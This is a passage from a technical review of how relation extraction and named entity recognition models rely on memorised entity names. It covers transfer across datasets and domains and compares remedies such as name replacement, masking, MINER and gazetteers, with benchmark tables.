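A good score from names alone shows that a shortcut exists, but not that an extractor given the whole sentence uses it. Some errors suggest that it does. In TACRED's training data, "Washington" occurs only as a state of residence, and BERT chose that relation for a woman described as born in Washington state. Peng and colleagues also sampled sentences that BERT got wrong only when the names were hidden. In 42% of them, BERT missed a clear pattern in the sentence, so it had probably been relying on the names instead. In another 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation without the names, and in the remaining 27%, hiding the names made the sentence ambiguous.

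Names can also help with entities absent from the training data. *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction* (2021) removed every test example whose entities occur in that data. Extractors given the names still outperformed those without them, so memorised training pairs cannot explain the benefit. Extractors also need some background knowledge. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025), which mainly studies transfer between datasets, gives the example of "Idaho businesswoman", which requires knowing that Idaho is a place.

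Later studies replaced the names in TACRED with others of the same type. In Wang, Hooi and colleagues' *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023), this lowered the F1 of LUKE, an encoder pretrained to represent entities as well as words, from 72.7 to 45.0. Part of the problem is TACRED's lack of variety, since its 15,509 test examples have only 420 different names as subjects. But the lower score is close to a worst case, because the test is adversarial. Whenever an extractor still gave the right answer, Wang and colleagues tried another name, up to 200 times.

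In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on names alone to find replacements that revealed little about the relation, and used GPT-2 to select the most natural sentences. LUKE's score fell from 70.8 to 44.4 on TACRED and from 88.9 to 39.4 on Re-TACRED, a relabelled version. These names are also not a random sample, so the drops overstate how much LUKE would lose on ordinary new names. But they show that its high benchmark scores depend heavily on which names the sentences contain.

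### Several candidates in one sentence

An extractor can also misread a sentence without recalling anything about the names. In "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a carpenter", an extractor that only checks for a birth, a person and a year will correctly connect Ed with 1561, but it may also give John the same birth year. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, argue that the TACRED dataset encourages this shortcut. Its annotators labelled only some of the entity pairs in each sentence, and only 3.46% of the sentences have pairs with different labels, so detecting that a sentence states a relation somewhere is usually enough.

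To measure the effect, they ran an extractor based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, on more than ten million Wikipedia sentences. They kept sentences where it assigned the same relation to at least two entity pairs, then labelled the pairs by hand. This produced a challenge set of 3,000 sentences and 10,844 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, including for models trained to answer questions rather than classify relations.

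| Model | Trained on | Relation holds | Relation does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | TACRED | 89.7 | 42.5 |
| BERT | TACRED | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| KnowBERT | TACRED | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | TACRED | 82.9 | 65.3 |
| SpanBERT | question answering | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| BERT | question answering | 62.9 | 70.9 |
| ALBERT | question answering | 71.5 | 78.8 |

SpanBERT's 42.5% is low partly because the sentences in the set were chosen using its own suspicious predictions. The other three TACRED models provide fairer evidence. KnowBERT and RoBERTa are about 20 points less accurate when the relation does not hold than when it does, while BERT is only five points less accurate. *FREDA* (2022) later used part of the set and again found that KnowBERT's recall was much higher than its precision.

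The question-answering models had to find the answers to questions such as "Who founded FB?" in the sentence. They rejected more of the wrong pairs but scored lower on TACRED itself, with an F1 of 52.0 to 61.4 against 67.5 to 71.5. To find a specific answer, a model must connect an event with the right participant, which TACRED seldom requires.

The training data seem to cause most of the problem. When Rosenman and colleagues added half of the challenge set to TACRED's training data, SpanBERT's accuracy on wrong pairs in the other half rose from 41.6% to 83.4%. Its accuracy on correct pairs fell by only four points, and its TACRED score hardly changed. Both halves come from the same selection process, so the improvement may be smaller on other text. Entity types may explain why PURE was less affected by false facts in the swap test, but they cannot solve this problem because the wrong candidate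 has the same type as the right one.

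## Does relation extraction carry over to new datasets and new relation types?

Relation extractors usually do much worse on a new dataset, even when it covers the relations they were trained on. In the most detailed recent comparison, fine-tuned models scored roughly 10 to 55 points lower on another dataset than on the one they were trained on. Part of this loss comes from the labels, because what counts as a relation differs between datasets. Relation types absent from training are also difficult, though written definitions of them help.

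Researchers can test a relation extractor on new entity pairs, new datasets or domains, or new relation types. New pairs in a relation seen in training mainly test whether the extractor recalls training triples. When the same relation appears in another dataset or domain, the wording and labelling rules differ. A new relation type is one that labels no training example. A new dataset nearly always contains new pairs too, and few studies separate the two effects.

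### The same relations in three datasets

*Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* tests transfer between three datasets. TACRED-RE is a version of TACRED in which professional annotators relabelled the difficult examples. NYT has automatic labels from Freebase. Biographical consists of Wikipedia sentences matched automatically to facts in two databases.

The researchers kept only relations about people's lives, because NYT and TACRED-RE share few others. They matched the labels by hand, for example by merging TACRED-RE's separate labels for city, state and country of birth into "place of birth". NYT and TACRED-RE then had six labels in common: place of birth, place of death, place lived, children, religion and no relation. Biographical shares all of these except place lived and religion.

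Each example already marks the two entities. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large and the open language model LLaMA 3.1 8B. They also prompted LLaMA without fine-tuning, using either no examples or five. The table gives macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. The Biographical column uses four labels and the other two use six.

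| Model | Source of training or examples | NYT | TACRED-RE | Biographical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | NYT | 81 | 26 | 48 |
| | TACRED-RE | 53 | 72 | 62 |
| | Biographical | – | – | 80 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | NYT | 87 | 45 | 30 |
| | TACRED-RE | 62 | 82 | 69 |
| | Biographical | – | – | 79 |
| LLaMA, five examples | NYT | 45 | 52 | 48 |
| | TACRED-RE | 39 | 63 | 51 |
| | Biographical | – | – | 53 |
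| LLaMA, no examples | none | 31 | 58 | 24 |

Models fine-tuned on NYT score highest on their own dataset but transfer worst, so a high score on the original dataset does not reliably predict transfer. After training on NYT, LLaMA does worse on Biographical than the much smaller DeBERTa. The researchers suggest that LLaMA overfitted NYT's wrong labels, although each fine-tuned score comes from a single training run.

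Prompting LLaMA with five examples from NYT worked better on the other datasets than fine-tuning on NYT did. With TACRED-RE as the source, fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning transfers well if the labels are good, whereas using a few examples in the prompt limits the harm from bad labels.

LLaMA without any examples scores a macro F1 of 58 on TACRED-RE, more than any model that learned from NYT. This lead disappears when only the four labels common to all three datasets count, as LLaMA then scores 62 with five NYT examples and still 58 without any. Macro F1 also does not show a serious weakness. When the prompt listed all 26 labels in the TACRED-RE subset, LLaMA without examples recognised only 1% of the pairs that have no relation, so it would produce many false relations on ordinary text.

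### How much of the loss comes from the labels?

The researchers attribute much of the loss to wrong labels, unclear negative classes and the rule that each example has only one relation. They looked at the scores for each relation and read 30 randomly chosen errors from each of four settings, but did not estimate how much each cause contributes.

On the NYT test set, LLaMA scores 24.7 points lower after training on TACRED-RE than after training on NYT. Its F1 for place of birth falls from 60 to 4. Since all six labels count equally, this one relation accounts for 9.3 points of the loss, more than a third. Sentences in NYT often don't support their location labels. For example, one sentence reports that Henryk Tomaszewski died at home in Warsaw, but its label is place of birth. A correct prediction for this sentence would be scored as an error. As a rough estimate, up to nine points of the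 loss may therefore reflect bad test labels.

After training on NYT, LLaMA correctly rejects 95% of the TACRED-RE pairs that have no relation, but its average recall on the five relations is only 27%. It even misses the relation in "My name is Ruben and I am from Holland". Bad test labels are a less likely explanation here than when testing on NYT, because people labelled TACRED-RE. The researchers think NYT's conflicting labels prevent a model from learning which words express a relation, so it answers "None" too often.

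Other differences between the datasets may also contribute. The NYT subset has about 10,000 examples, compared with 27,000 in the TACRED-RE subset. Nearly all of NYT's entities are proper names, while 17% of the first entities in TACRED-RE are pronouns. Automatic labelling does not always lead to poor transfer. LLaMA scores 65 on TACRED-RE over the four common labels after fine-tuning on Biographical, which is also automatically labelled, compared with 43 after fine-tuning on NYT.

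The negative classes are hard to compare because NYT has no clear definition of "None", and Biographical has an "Other" class intended for relations outside its list. The researchers treated "Other" as no relation after reading 30 examples, but the class also contains "Ida Freund was born in Austria", so a model that answers "place of birth" for that sentence is marked wrong. LLaMA fine-tuned on TACRED-RE classified 68% of the "Other" pairs as having no relation, and it often gave the rest a relation from TACRED-RE's longer list.

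The one-relation rule causes errors when a sentence contains several relations but the example has only one label. The researchers argue that models then lose points for detecting a relation that is there. This is only partly convincing, because each example marks the two entities whose relation the model must classify. In a sentence about a resident of Bridgehampton who died in San Francisco, the marked entities were the two places, and the model predicted "place of death". That relation holds between the resident and San Francisco, not between the two places. Rosenman and colleagues found the same kind of error in TACRED models.

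Similar vocabulary did not guarantee better transfer. Biographical shares more words with NYT than with TACRED-RE, yet models trained on TACRED-RE did better on it than models trained on NYT. The researchers conclude that label quality matters more than shared vocabulary, but they compared too few datasets to separate the effect of label quality from the effects of dataset size and variety.

The study does not report separate scores for seen and unseen entity pairs, so its results cannot show whether extractors' scores drop more on unseen pairs. Some of the high scores on the dataset an extractor was trained on may come from recalling training triples, which are common in NYT, and this advantage would disappear on another dataset.

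### Six domains with one set of labels

Bassignana and Plank (2022) avoided the problem of matching labels in *CrossRE* by annotating six domains with the same 17 relation types. The dataset has 5,265 English sentences. The news sentences come from CoNLL03, and those on politics, natural science, music, literature and artificial intelligence come from Wikipedia. The training sets are deliberately small, with 100 to 164 sentences per domain.

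Their own experiments stayed within each domain. BERT averaged a macro F1 of 28.3 when it was given the related entity pairs and only had to classify the relation. The cross-domain results come from *Silver Syntax Pre-training for Cross-Domain Relation Extraction* (Bassignana, Ginter and colleagues, 2023). That paper's extractor also had to detect which pairs were related, which made the scores much lower. The table compares BERT trained on the test domain with BERT trained on each of the other five.

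| Test domain | Trained on the same domain | Average of the other five | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.0 | 8.9 | 16.1 (politics) |
| Politics | 11.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 (music) |
| Natural science | 8.6 | 7.6 | 11.0 (AI) |
| Music | 19.0 | 7.0 | 12.5 (literature) |
| Literature | 17.2 | 6.4 | 10.4 (music) |
| AI | 15.6 | 6.5 | 9.8 (literature) |

Macro F1 averages 13.8 when the training and test data come from the same domain and 7.2 when they come from different domains. But models tested on news do better when trained on politics than on news, probably because the politics training set contains 502 relations and the news set only 175.

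The domains in CrossRE share labels but differ in how often each relation occurs. "General affiliation", which links songs and musicians to genres, makes up 27.5% of the relations in music and 1.5% in news. "Artifact", which connects works to their makers, occurs 612 times in music and once in news. An extractor trained on news therefore has almost no chance of learning the "artifact" relation, and the extractor scores between 1.0 and 1.5 on the other five domains. Testing across domains in CrossRE thus partly measures how well an extractor handles relation types that are almost absent from its training data.

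Bassignana and colleagues tried to improve transfer by first training BERT on grammatical links between words, which a parser can label automatically. Five of the six extractors improved, by 0.7 points on average, while the news extractor got worse. These results are dated, and the scores are too low for practical use.

### Learning from written definitions

Human annotators handle new relation types by reading a guide that defines them. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *R1-RE*, put such a guide in the prompt and used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason from it. For each training sentence, the model generates several answers with written reasoning, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

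The experiments tested transfer between SemEval-2010, a public dataset with general relations such as "component-whole", and MDKG, a private dataset about mental illness with relations such as "risk factor of". The datasets have different lists of relation types, so training a model on one and testing it on the other changes both the domain and the relation types. The table gives accuracy on 500 test sentences from each dataset.

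| Model | MDKG | SemEval-2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 35.2 | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the other dataset | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the other dataset | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the same dataset | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same dataset | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.1 | 81.3 |

Fine-tuning scores slightly higher on the dataset used for training, but reinforcement learning scores about 15 points higher on the other dataset, though still more than 20 points below a model trained on that dataset. Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from learning the answer format, which both datasets share. Including the guide in the prompt, instead of only listing the relation types, raises the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the other dataset by about ten points.

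Dai and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o and Claude do better on SemEval-2010 because its public test data leaked into their pretraining. The table is consistent with this, but the general relations may just be easier for a model with no task-specific training.

*LA-RL* (2026) reports that a model trained on scientific text with reinforcement learning beat Qwen2.5-7B without that training on CoNLL04 and a version of NYT, but it presents this only as a supporting observation. *Goldsmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the definition used for labelling rather than the model. GPT-5.5 labels 15 expert-annotated examples, and an editor model rewrites the definition in response to the errors. The system keeps a new version only if it reduces the errors on those examples. The paper reports better labelling on several tasks, including relations from CrossRE, when the new definition is combined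 with retrieved examples and human review.

### Relation types absent from training

An ordinary classifier has one output for each relation type in its training data, so it cannot predict a new type. *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) describes several ways around this. One method turns each relation into a question and looks for the answer in the text. Another writes the relation as a short statement and checks whether the text implies it. ZS-BERT represents sentences and relation types in the same vector space, so it can compare a sentence with types that were not in its training data.

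Researchers usually test such methods by removing all examples of some relation types from the training data and testing only on those types. *Document-Level Zero-Shot Relation Extraction with Entity Side Information* (2026) follows the standard procedure of holding out 5, 10 or 15 types at random. It repeats the random selection three times for each number because some types are much easier than others.

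Scores can be low even for relation types that appear in training but are rare. Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction*, trained a small language model to extract facts about people from Wikipedia. The version trained on frequent properties, such as date of birth, had a macro F1 of 96, while the version trained on rare properties, such as aliases, which had 14 examples, had a macro F1 of 64.

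*The Answer Lies Within* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on relation types that are absent from training and withholds the names of the types. Given one example sentence for a relation, the model must decide whether a second sentence expresses the same relation. The baseline, Semantic Rule Matcher, combines a small neural classifier with rules. CogRE is a prompt that makes a language model summarise both sentences, pick out the phrases that express the relation and then compare them. The table gives F1 scores, and the last row for each model adds reinforcement learning with an extra reward for mentioning phrases typical of a relation.

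| Method | One-shot TACRED | One-shot NYT29 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Rule Matcher | 24.5 | 16.8 |
| Phi-4, simple reasoning | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Phi-4, CogRE | 31.1 | 17.3 |
| Phi-4, CogRE and reinforcement learning | 37.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, simple reasoning | 9.7 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CogRE | 28.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CogRE and reinforcement learning | 32.6 | 48.1 |

Training on some relation types improves results on others, but even the best F1 is below 50. Guo and colleagues tested Phi-4 on a third dataset, from Wikidata, where training on NYT29 raised F1 from 9.3 to 31.8. The published percentages imply that the untrained model found 27 of the 51 matching sentences and made 504 false matches, while the trained model found 14 and made 23 false matches. The improvement came entirely from the drop in false matches, since the trained model recognised fewer of the new relations.

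Some of the errors are hard to avoid in this design. The example "Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki" expresses TACRED's relation for a person's alternative name. A model wrongly matched it with a sentence about the company Arcandor's former name, but nothing in the example shows that the relation only covers people. Models also confused the city of a company's headquarters with the country, and a written definition would make that distinction clear.

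Large language models can also classify relations without training on the task. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the allowed labels for seven general datasets, but no examples. Average F1 was 69 for GPT-5.4 and 66 for Claude, compared with 83 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. GPT-5.4 trailed the Qwen model by 12 points on TACRED (53 to 65) and by 6 on CoNLL04 (93 to 99).

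The comparison shows that training on the target dataset helps, but does not test transfer, because the small models had training examples from every dataset in the test. The prompts were also minimal, and GPT-5.4 ran without extra reasoning, so better instructions might narrow the gap. *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar benefit with a larger open model, Gemma 4 31B. Fine-tuning it on SemEval-2010 added more than 22 points of macro F1 over prompting, in both English and a Romanian translation.

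Models fine-tuned on several datasets at once can also mix up the datasets' labels. One of Christou and Tsoumakas's models, a Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, averaged only 28 because it answered with labels from the wrong dataset, such as Wikidata's relation names on TACRED sentences. Adding two examples to the prompts, in both training and testing, raised its average to 82.

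## Which changes to training improve results on unseen names?

Training that weakens the link between a name and its label usually improves results on unseen names, though it sometimes slightly lowers results on seen ones. In relation extraction, hiding the names usually lowers scores, because even an unfamiliar name provides useful information. Name lists can help a great deal, but mostly by turning unseen names into known ones.

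If memorised names cause part of the gap, a tagger that learns less from them should find more unseen names and perhaps fewer seen ones. Kim and Kang test this most directly, because they report recall separately for each group.

### Learning less from predictable words

In BC5CDR's training data, "encephalopathy" always begins a disease name, so BioBERT failed to extract the full name "acute encephalopathy". Kim and Kang read 100 of BioBERT's errors on unseen diseases and attributed 36 of them to similar patterns in the training data.

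Their remedy first counts how often each word has each tag in the training data, which gives probabilities b. During training, it combines these with the tagger's own probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This method multiplies the tagger's probability for each tag by how often the word has that tag in the training data, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a word is tagged B in 90% of its occurrences and O in the rest, and a new tagger gives B, I and O a third each. The combined probability of B is 90%. If B is correct, the training loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11 instead of −log(1/3) = 1.10, so the tagger learns little from this word. At test time, the tagger uses only its own probabilities, p.

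The table shows recall before and after this change.

| Test data | Tagger | Memorisable | Synonyms | New concepts | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | BERT | 95.0 → 93.1 | 79.0 → 80.0 | 70.7 → 73.2 | 85.6 → 84.5 |
| | BioBERT | 95.5 → 94.2 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 84.1 → 86.1 | 88.6 → 87.5 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | BERT | 91.5 → 89.9 | 64.0 → 66.2 | 63.4 → 64.7 | 79.9 → 78.3 |
| | BioBERT | 93.2 → 92.3 | 74.9 → 77.1 | 73.7 → 74.7 | 84.3 → 83.3 |
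| BC5CDR, chemicals | BERT | 97.0 → 96.6 | 72.4 → 73.7 | 81.1 → 83.9 | 89.9 → 89.0 |
| | BioBERT | 97.8 → 97.1 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 87.0 → 88.2 | 92.6 → 92.1 |

In all six rows, recall falls on memorisable names and rises on both unseen groups, as the memorisation explanation predicts. But the changes are small and most of the gap remains, so either these habits cause only a minor part of the gap or the method removes only some of them.

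Overall F1 falls mainly because precision falls. Kim and Kang examined 100 cases that BioBERT got right without the remedy but wrong with it, and found 23 strange predictions, such as labelling "Loss of" as a disease or leaving the final "syndrome" off a disease name. The remedy helped some oddly shaped names much more than others. Recall rose from 71.1% to 90.0% on "Precocious Puberty", but only from 45.7% to 47.3% on "COVID-19".

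### Replacing names in the training sentences

A simpler remedy is to copy training sentences and replace their names with others of the same type. In an example from *MINER* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2022), "Iceland" replaces "Berlin". The method in the last row below also adds a version of the sentence with the name hidden.

| Version | Sentence | Evidence for a location |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Berlin is wonderful in the winter | "Berlin", its capital letter, the context |
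| Replaced | Iceland is wonderful in the winter | "Iceland", its capital letter, the context |
| Hidden | ___ is wonderful in the winter | the context |

Replacing "Berlin" with another place name removes the association between Berlin and this sentence, but the tagger can still use the new name and its capital letter as evidence. Hiding the name removes that evidence too, and the remaining context would fit "soup" as well as a city's name.

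*An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition* (Dai and Adel, 2020) tested this form of replacement on materials science texts (MaSciP) and patient reports (i2b2-2010). The program randomly decides whether to replace each name. If it does, it picks another name of the same type from the training set and adjusts the tags if the new name is longer or shorter. With 50 training sentences, replacement raised SciBERT's F1 from 68.1 to 70.5 on MaSciP and from 35.1 to 40.1 on i2b2-2010. With the complete training sets, F1 rose from 79.8 to 80.0 on MaSciP and stayed at 87.8 on i2b2-2010.

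These are overall scores, so they do not show which names benefited. Replacing single words with others that have the same tag helped SciBERT almost as much on average, by 1.0 points against 1.2, so much of the benefit may come from more varied sentences. Replacement from the training set is also a weak test of memorisation, because "Iceland" is still a location every time it appears.

Other sources can supply names that are new to the tagger, and *An Experimental Study on Data Augmentation Techniques for Named Entity Recognition* (2024) makes this distinction explicitly. *Data Augmentation for Robust Character Detection in Fantasy Novels* (2023) inserts typical fantasy names into training sentences to prepare a tagger for that genre.

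Random replacement can also produce nonsense. In an example from *Entity-to-Text based Data Augmentation for various Named Entity Recognition Tasks* (2022), "EU's German wing" becomes "EU's World War Two wing", because both names are of the miscellaneous type. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) therefore also uses a language model, LLaMA 3, to choose replacements. However, according to *Named Entity Recognition in COVID-19 tweets with Entity Knowledge Augmentation* (2025), an earlier method based on language models often generated vague or unsuitable names in specialist domains.

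### MINER: limiting what the representation keeps

MINER uses the same replaced sentences but adds two training objectives that compare each sentence with its copy. It classifies stretches of words, and a narrow layer first compresses each stretch into a vector of 50 numbers. Let x₁ be the sentence about Berlin, x₂ the copy about Iceland, and z₁ and z₂ the compressed vectors for the two names. Mutual information, I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The information that z₁ keeps about x₁ has two parts:

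I(x₁; z₁) = I(z₁; x₂) + I(x₁; z₁ | x₂)

The first part is what z₁ shares with the sentence about Iceland, such as the context and the typical form of a place name. The second is specific to Berlin. MINER tries to increase the first and reduce the second, through this loss:

L = L<sub>base</sub> + γL<sub>gi</sub> + βL<sub>si</sub>

L<sub>base</sub> is the ordinary classification loss. L<sub>gi</sub> is low when z₁ is more similar to z₂ than to vectors from other sentences. L<sub>si</sub> measures the difference between the probability distributions that produce z₁ and z₂, so reducing it removes details specific to one name. The weights γ and β must be small because F1 falls when either is too large.

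The table gives overall F1 with the large version of BERT. In the last two rows, the test names are either misspelt or replaced with unfamiliar ones.

| Test set | Unseen names | BERT | Replacement only | MINER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT17 | 100% | 51.8 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| JNLPBA | 77% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| TwitterNER | 62% | 71.6 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CoNLL03, misspelt | 71% | 81.8 | 81.7 | 87.1 |
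| CoNLL03, replaced | 96% | 64.4 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

MINER improves results by 2.7 points on WNUT17, where every name is unseen. It improves them by 13.6 points on CoNLL03 with replaced names, but that test closely resembles MINER's training procedure. Name replacement alone provides more than half of the improvement on JNLPBA and TwitterNER, but little of it on WNUT17.

Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary information bottleneck, which compresses everything without comparing pairs of sentences. It scored slightly below plain BERT on WNUT17, JNLPBA and TwitterNER, which suggests that the choice of what information to discard matters. They do not report F1 on the original CoNLL03 test set or on seen names alone, so it is unknown whether MINER reduces performance on seen names.

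### Hiding or disturbing names in NER

Ghaddar and colleagues did measure the cost on ordinary text. They tried three changes to BERT's fine-tuning:

- Masking adds copies of training sentences in which a placeholder hides a name. They used only names with at least three ordinary words before or after them.
- Freezing keeps the lower half of BERT fixed, to preserve what it learned about context in pretraining.
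- Adversarial noise adds a learned vector to a name's representation. The vector for "New York" might carry the signal of a person, while the correct label remains location. The tagger can then rely less on the name.

| Training on CoNLL03 | CoNLL03 test | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8 | 75.6 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 92.7 | 86.1 |
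| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 |

The combined method removes more than half of the errors on misleading names with no visible loss of performance within CoNLL03. In seven other languages, it raised F1 on misleading names by 3 to 10 points and lowered ordinary test scores by 0.6 to 1.5. Ghaddar and colleagues consider those losses statistically insignificant, though they occurred in all seven languages. The gains are on misleading names, so they do not show how much the method would help with unseen ones.

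### Masking names in relation extraction

In relation extraction, masking usually replaces both names with their types in training and testing, so "Bill was born in Seattle" becomes "PERSON was born in CITY". The extractor then can't memorise that Bill was born in Seattle, and in principle it treats seen and unseen names identically. This can close the gap between scores on seen and unseen names without improving the score on unseen names.

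*An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction* compares masking names with giving the model both the name and its type. On test examples whose entities never occur in training, BERT-large scored 75.8 with masking and 77.0 with names and types on TACRED, and 85.6 and 89.8 on Re-TACRED. Masking lowered RoBERTa's scores even more, but part of that drop probably comes from the placeholders that replace the names, because RoBERTa also did worse when other new symbols marked the names.

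A name can reveal details that a broad type omits. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a sentence refers to a boy as both "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw". When types replaced the names, BERT failed to recognise the second as an alternative name for the first.

*A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) compares several remedies on general, financial and biomedical text. Its "out-of-domain" test uses the original sentences with new names, so the domain stays the same. Its own method mixes each name's input vector equally with a noisy one. A penalty pushes the noisy vector towards a standard random distribution, limiting what it can reveal about the name. The table gives F1 for LUKE on original and replaced names.

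| Training | TACRED | REFinD (finance) | BioRED (biomedicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.1, 63.8 | 75.0, 73.4 | 56.9, 51.8 |
| Masking | 63.6, 61.7 | 71.4, 71.4 | 53.2, 40.2 |
| Replacement | 66.6, 60.3 | 74.3, 72.9 | 56.2, 46.7 |
| Noisy mixture | 70.4, 66.5 | 75.4, 74.8 | 61.2, 58.7 |

On TACRED, masking narrows the gap between the two tests from 7.3 points to 1.9, but only because it lowers the score on original names more than the score on replaced names. The noisy mixture raises all three scores on replaced names and lowers the score on TACRED's original names by less than a point. With masking, the scores on the two BioRED tests differ by 13 points. This is puzzling if the placeholders also hid the names during testing, because the extractor's input would then be almost the same in both tests.

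Partial masking may be a better compromise. *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction* (2020) got its best results on a debiased test by masking only some names, chosen by frequency.

Replacing names alone lowers LUKE's scores in these tests, but He and colleagues obtained large gains with MixDebias. This method replaces the names in a training sentence with others of the same type from the training set, then penalises any difference between the relation probabilities for the two versions. It also gives less weight to examples that the extractor solves with the names but not from context alone.

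On the MixDebias paper's test with replaced names, the method raised LUKE's F1 from 44.4 to 62.4 on TACRED and from 39.4 to 77.7 on Re-TACRED. It lowered LUKE's F1 by about one point on the original tests. Five other methods gained at most 4.1 points on the replaced TACRED names. One of these was CoRE, from *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022), which estimates the names' influence on each prediction and corrects for it after training. As with MINER, the test resembles MixDebias's training procedure, so the gains on naturally occurring new names may be smaller.

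### Contrastive pretraining with partly masked names

Peng and colleagues changed the pretraining instead of the fine-tuning. They collected 867,278 Wikipedia sentences whose entity pairs have a relation in the database Wikidata. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose two sentences whose pairs have the same relation, such as one about SpaceX and Elon Musk and another about Microsoft and Bill Gates.
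2. Hide each name with a probability of 70%.
3. Train BERT to give these two sentences more similar vectors than sentences with other relations.

If x<sub>A</sub> and x<sub>B</sub> are the vectors of the matching sentences and x<sub>i</sub> are those of the others, the loss is

L = −log [exp(x<sub>A</sub>·x<sub>B</sub>) / (exp(x<sub>A</sub>·x<sub>B</sub>) + Σ exp(x<sub>A</sub>·x<sub>i</sub>))]

The extra pretraining also includes BERT's usual task of predicting hidden words, so that the model retains its general knowledge of language. Some names stay visible so that the model can still learn what names indicate about types. The table shows scores for BERT with and without the extra pretraining, using different shares of the labelled data.

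| Dataset | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 21.1 → 48.5 | 57.9 → 63.3 | 68.3 → 69.5 |
| Wiki80 | 55.9 → 82.7 | 82.9 → 89.3 | 91.3 → 92.2 |
| ChemProt | 36.2 → 36.1 | 63.4 → 70.8 | 79.2 → 80.6 |

The method helps most when labelled data is scarce, and it also helps in a new domain. When the extractor was trained on Wikipedia relations and then had to choose among five biomedical relation types, given one example of each, the method raised accuracy from 74.6% to 79.7%.

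None of these scores separates seen from unseen names. The comparison with BERT also can't isolate the effect of masking, because the new model had extra training on relations. With 1% of TACRED, F1 from names alone rose from 22.0 to 35.0, so the pretraining improved the model's use of names as well as context.

### Name lists

A name list, or gazetteer, can give the tagger information missing from its training data. *Improving Neural Named Entity Recognition with Gazetteers* (Song, Lawrie and colleagues, 2020) adds input features that show whether a word belongs to a listed name, and reports gains in English and Chinese. *MultiCoNER* (2022), a multilingual benchmark of difficult names, tests GEMNET, a tagger that computes one representation from the text and another from the list. A gate weighs the two because list matches can be ambiguous. "Bank of America", for example, can match both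 a company and a location. GEMNET raised F1 by an average of 30 points over the baseline, but the benchmark does not report separate figures for names absent from training.

The benefit of name lists depends on their coverage. *USTC-NELSLIP at SemEval-2022 Task 11* (2022) built an English list of about a million names from Wikidata. It covers 94% of the corporations in the competition's training and validation data but only 18% of the persons, the type with the most unseen names in CoNLL03. A Bengali list of 73,000 names covers 20% of names on average. The lists in *USTC-NELSLIP at SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023) cover about 35% of names under the next year's more detailed types.

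Lists can also supply names for new training sentences. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2024) did this for NER in speech in *I've Heard of You!*. GPT-3.5 writes a sentence around one or two listed names, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. The system discards the recording if a speech recogniser's transcript differs too much from the original sentence. Adding this data to general Chinese training data raised F1 in a new domain from 27.9 to 60.8.

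The list contained 98.7% of the names in the Chinese test set, so few of them remained unseen after this training. The result shows how useful a good list can be, but provides little evidence about names that no list contains. Yu and colleagues could compile names about 24 times faster than annotate speech, so the approach may still be worthwhile where new names appear in predictable places, such as product catalogues.

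### Fine-tuned generative models

The 2025 tests by Mensah and colleagues and by He and colleagues use encoders, so they do not show whether the same remedies work for generative language models. Generative models can also learn to favour a word's most frequent type, which is the error these remedies target. *Padārtha* examines 1,227 Sanskrit mentions whose correct type differs from the most frequent type for that word. On these mentions, fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen, like the encoder MuRIL, predicted the frequent but wrong type about as often as the correct one, or more often.

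*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion that fine-tuned models recognise entities instead of relying on memorised labels. It bases this on models fine-tuned with arbitrary symbols in place of type names such as "person", so that they can't recall from pretraining which label belongs to a name. But a model could still memorise which symbol accompanied each name during fine-tuning, and the Sanskrit errors suggest that this kind of memorisation persists.

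## Have large language models closed the gap between seen and unseen names?

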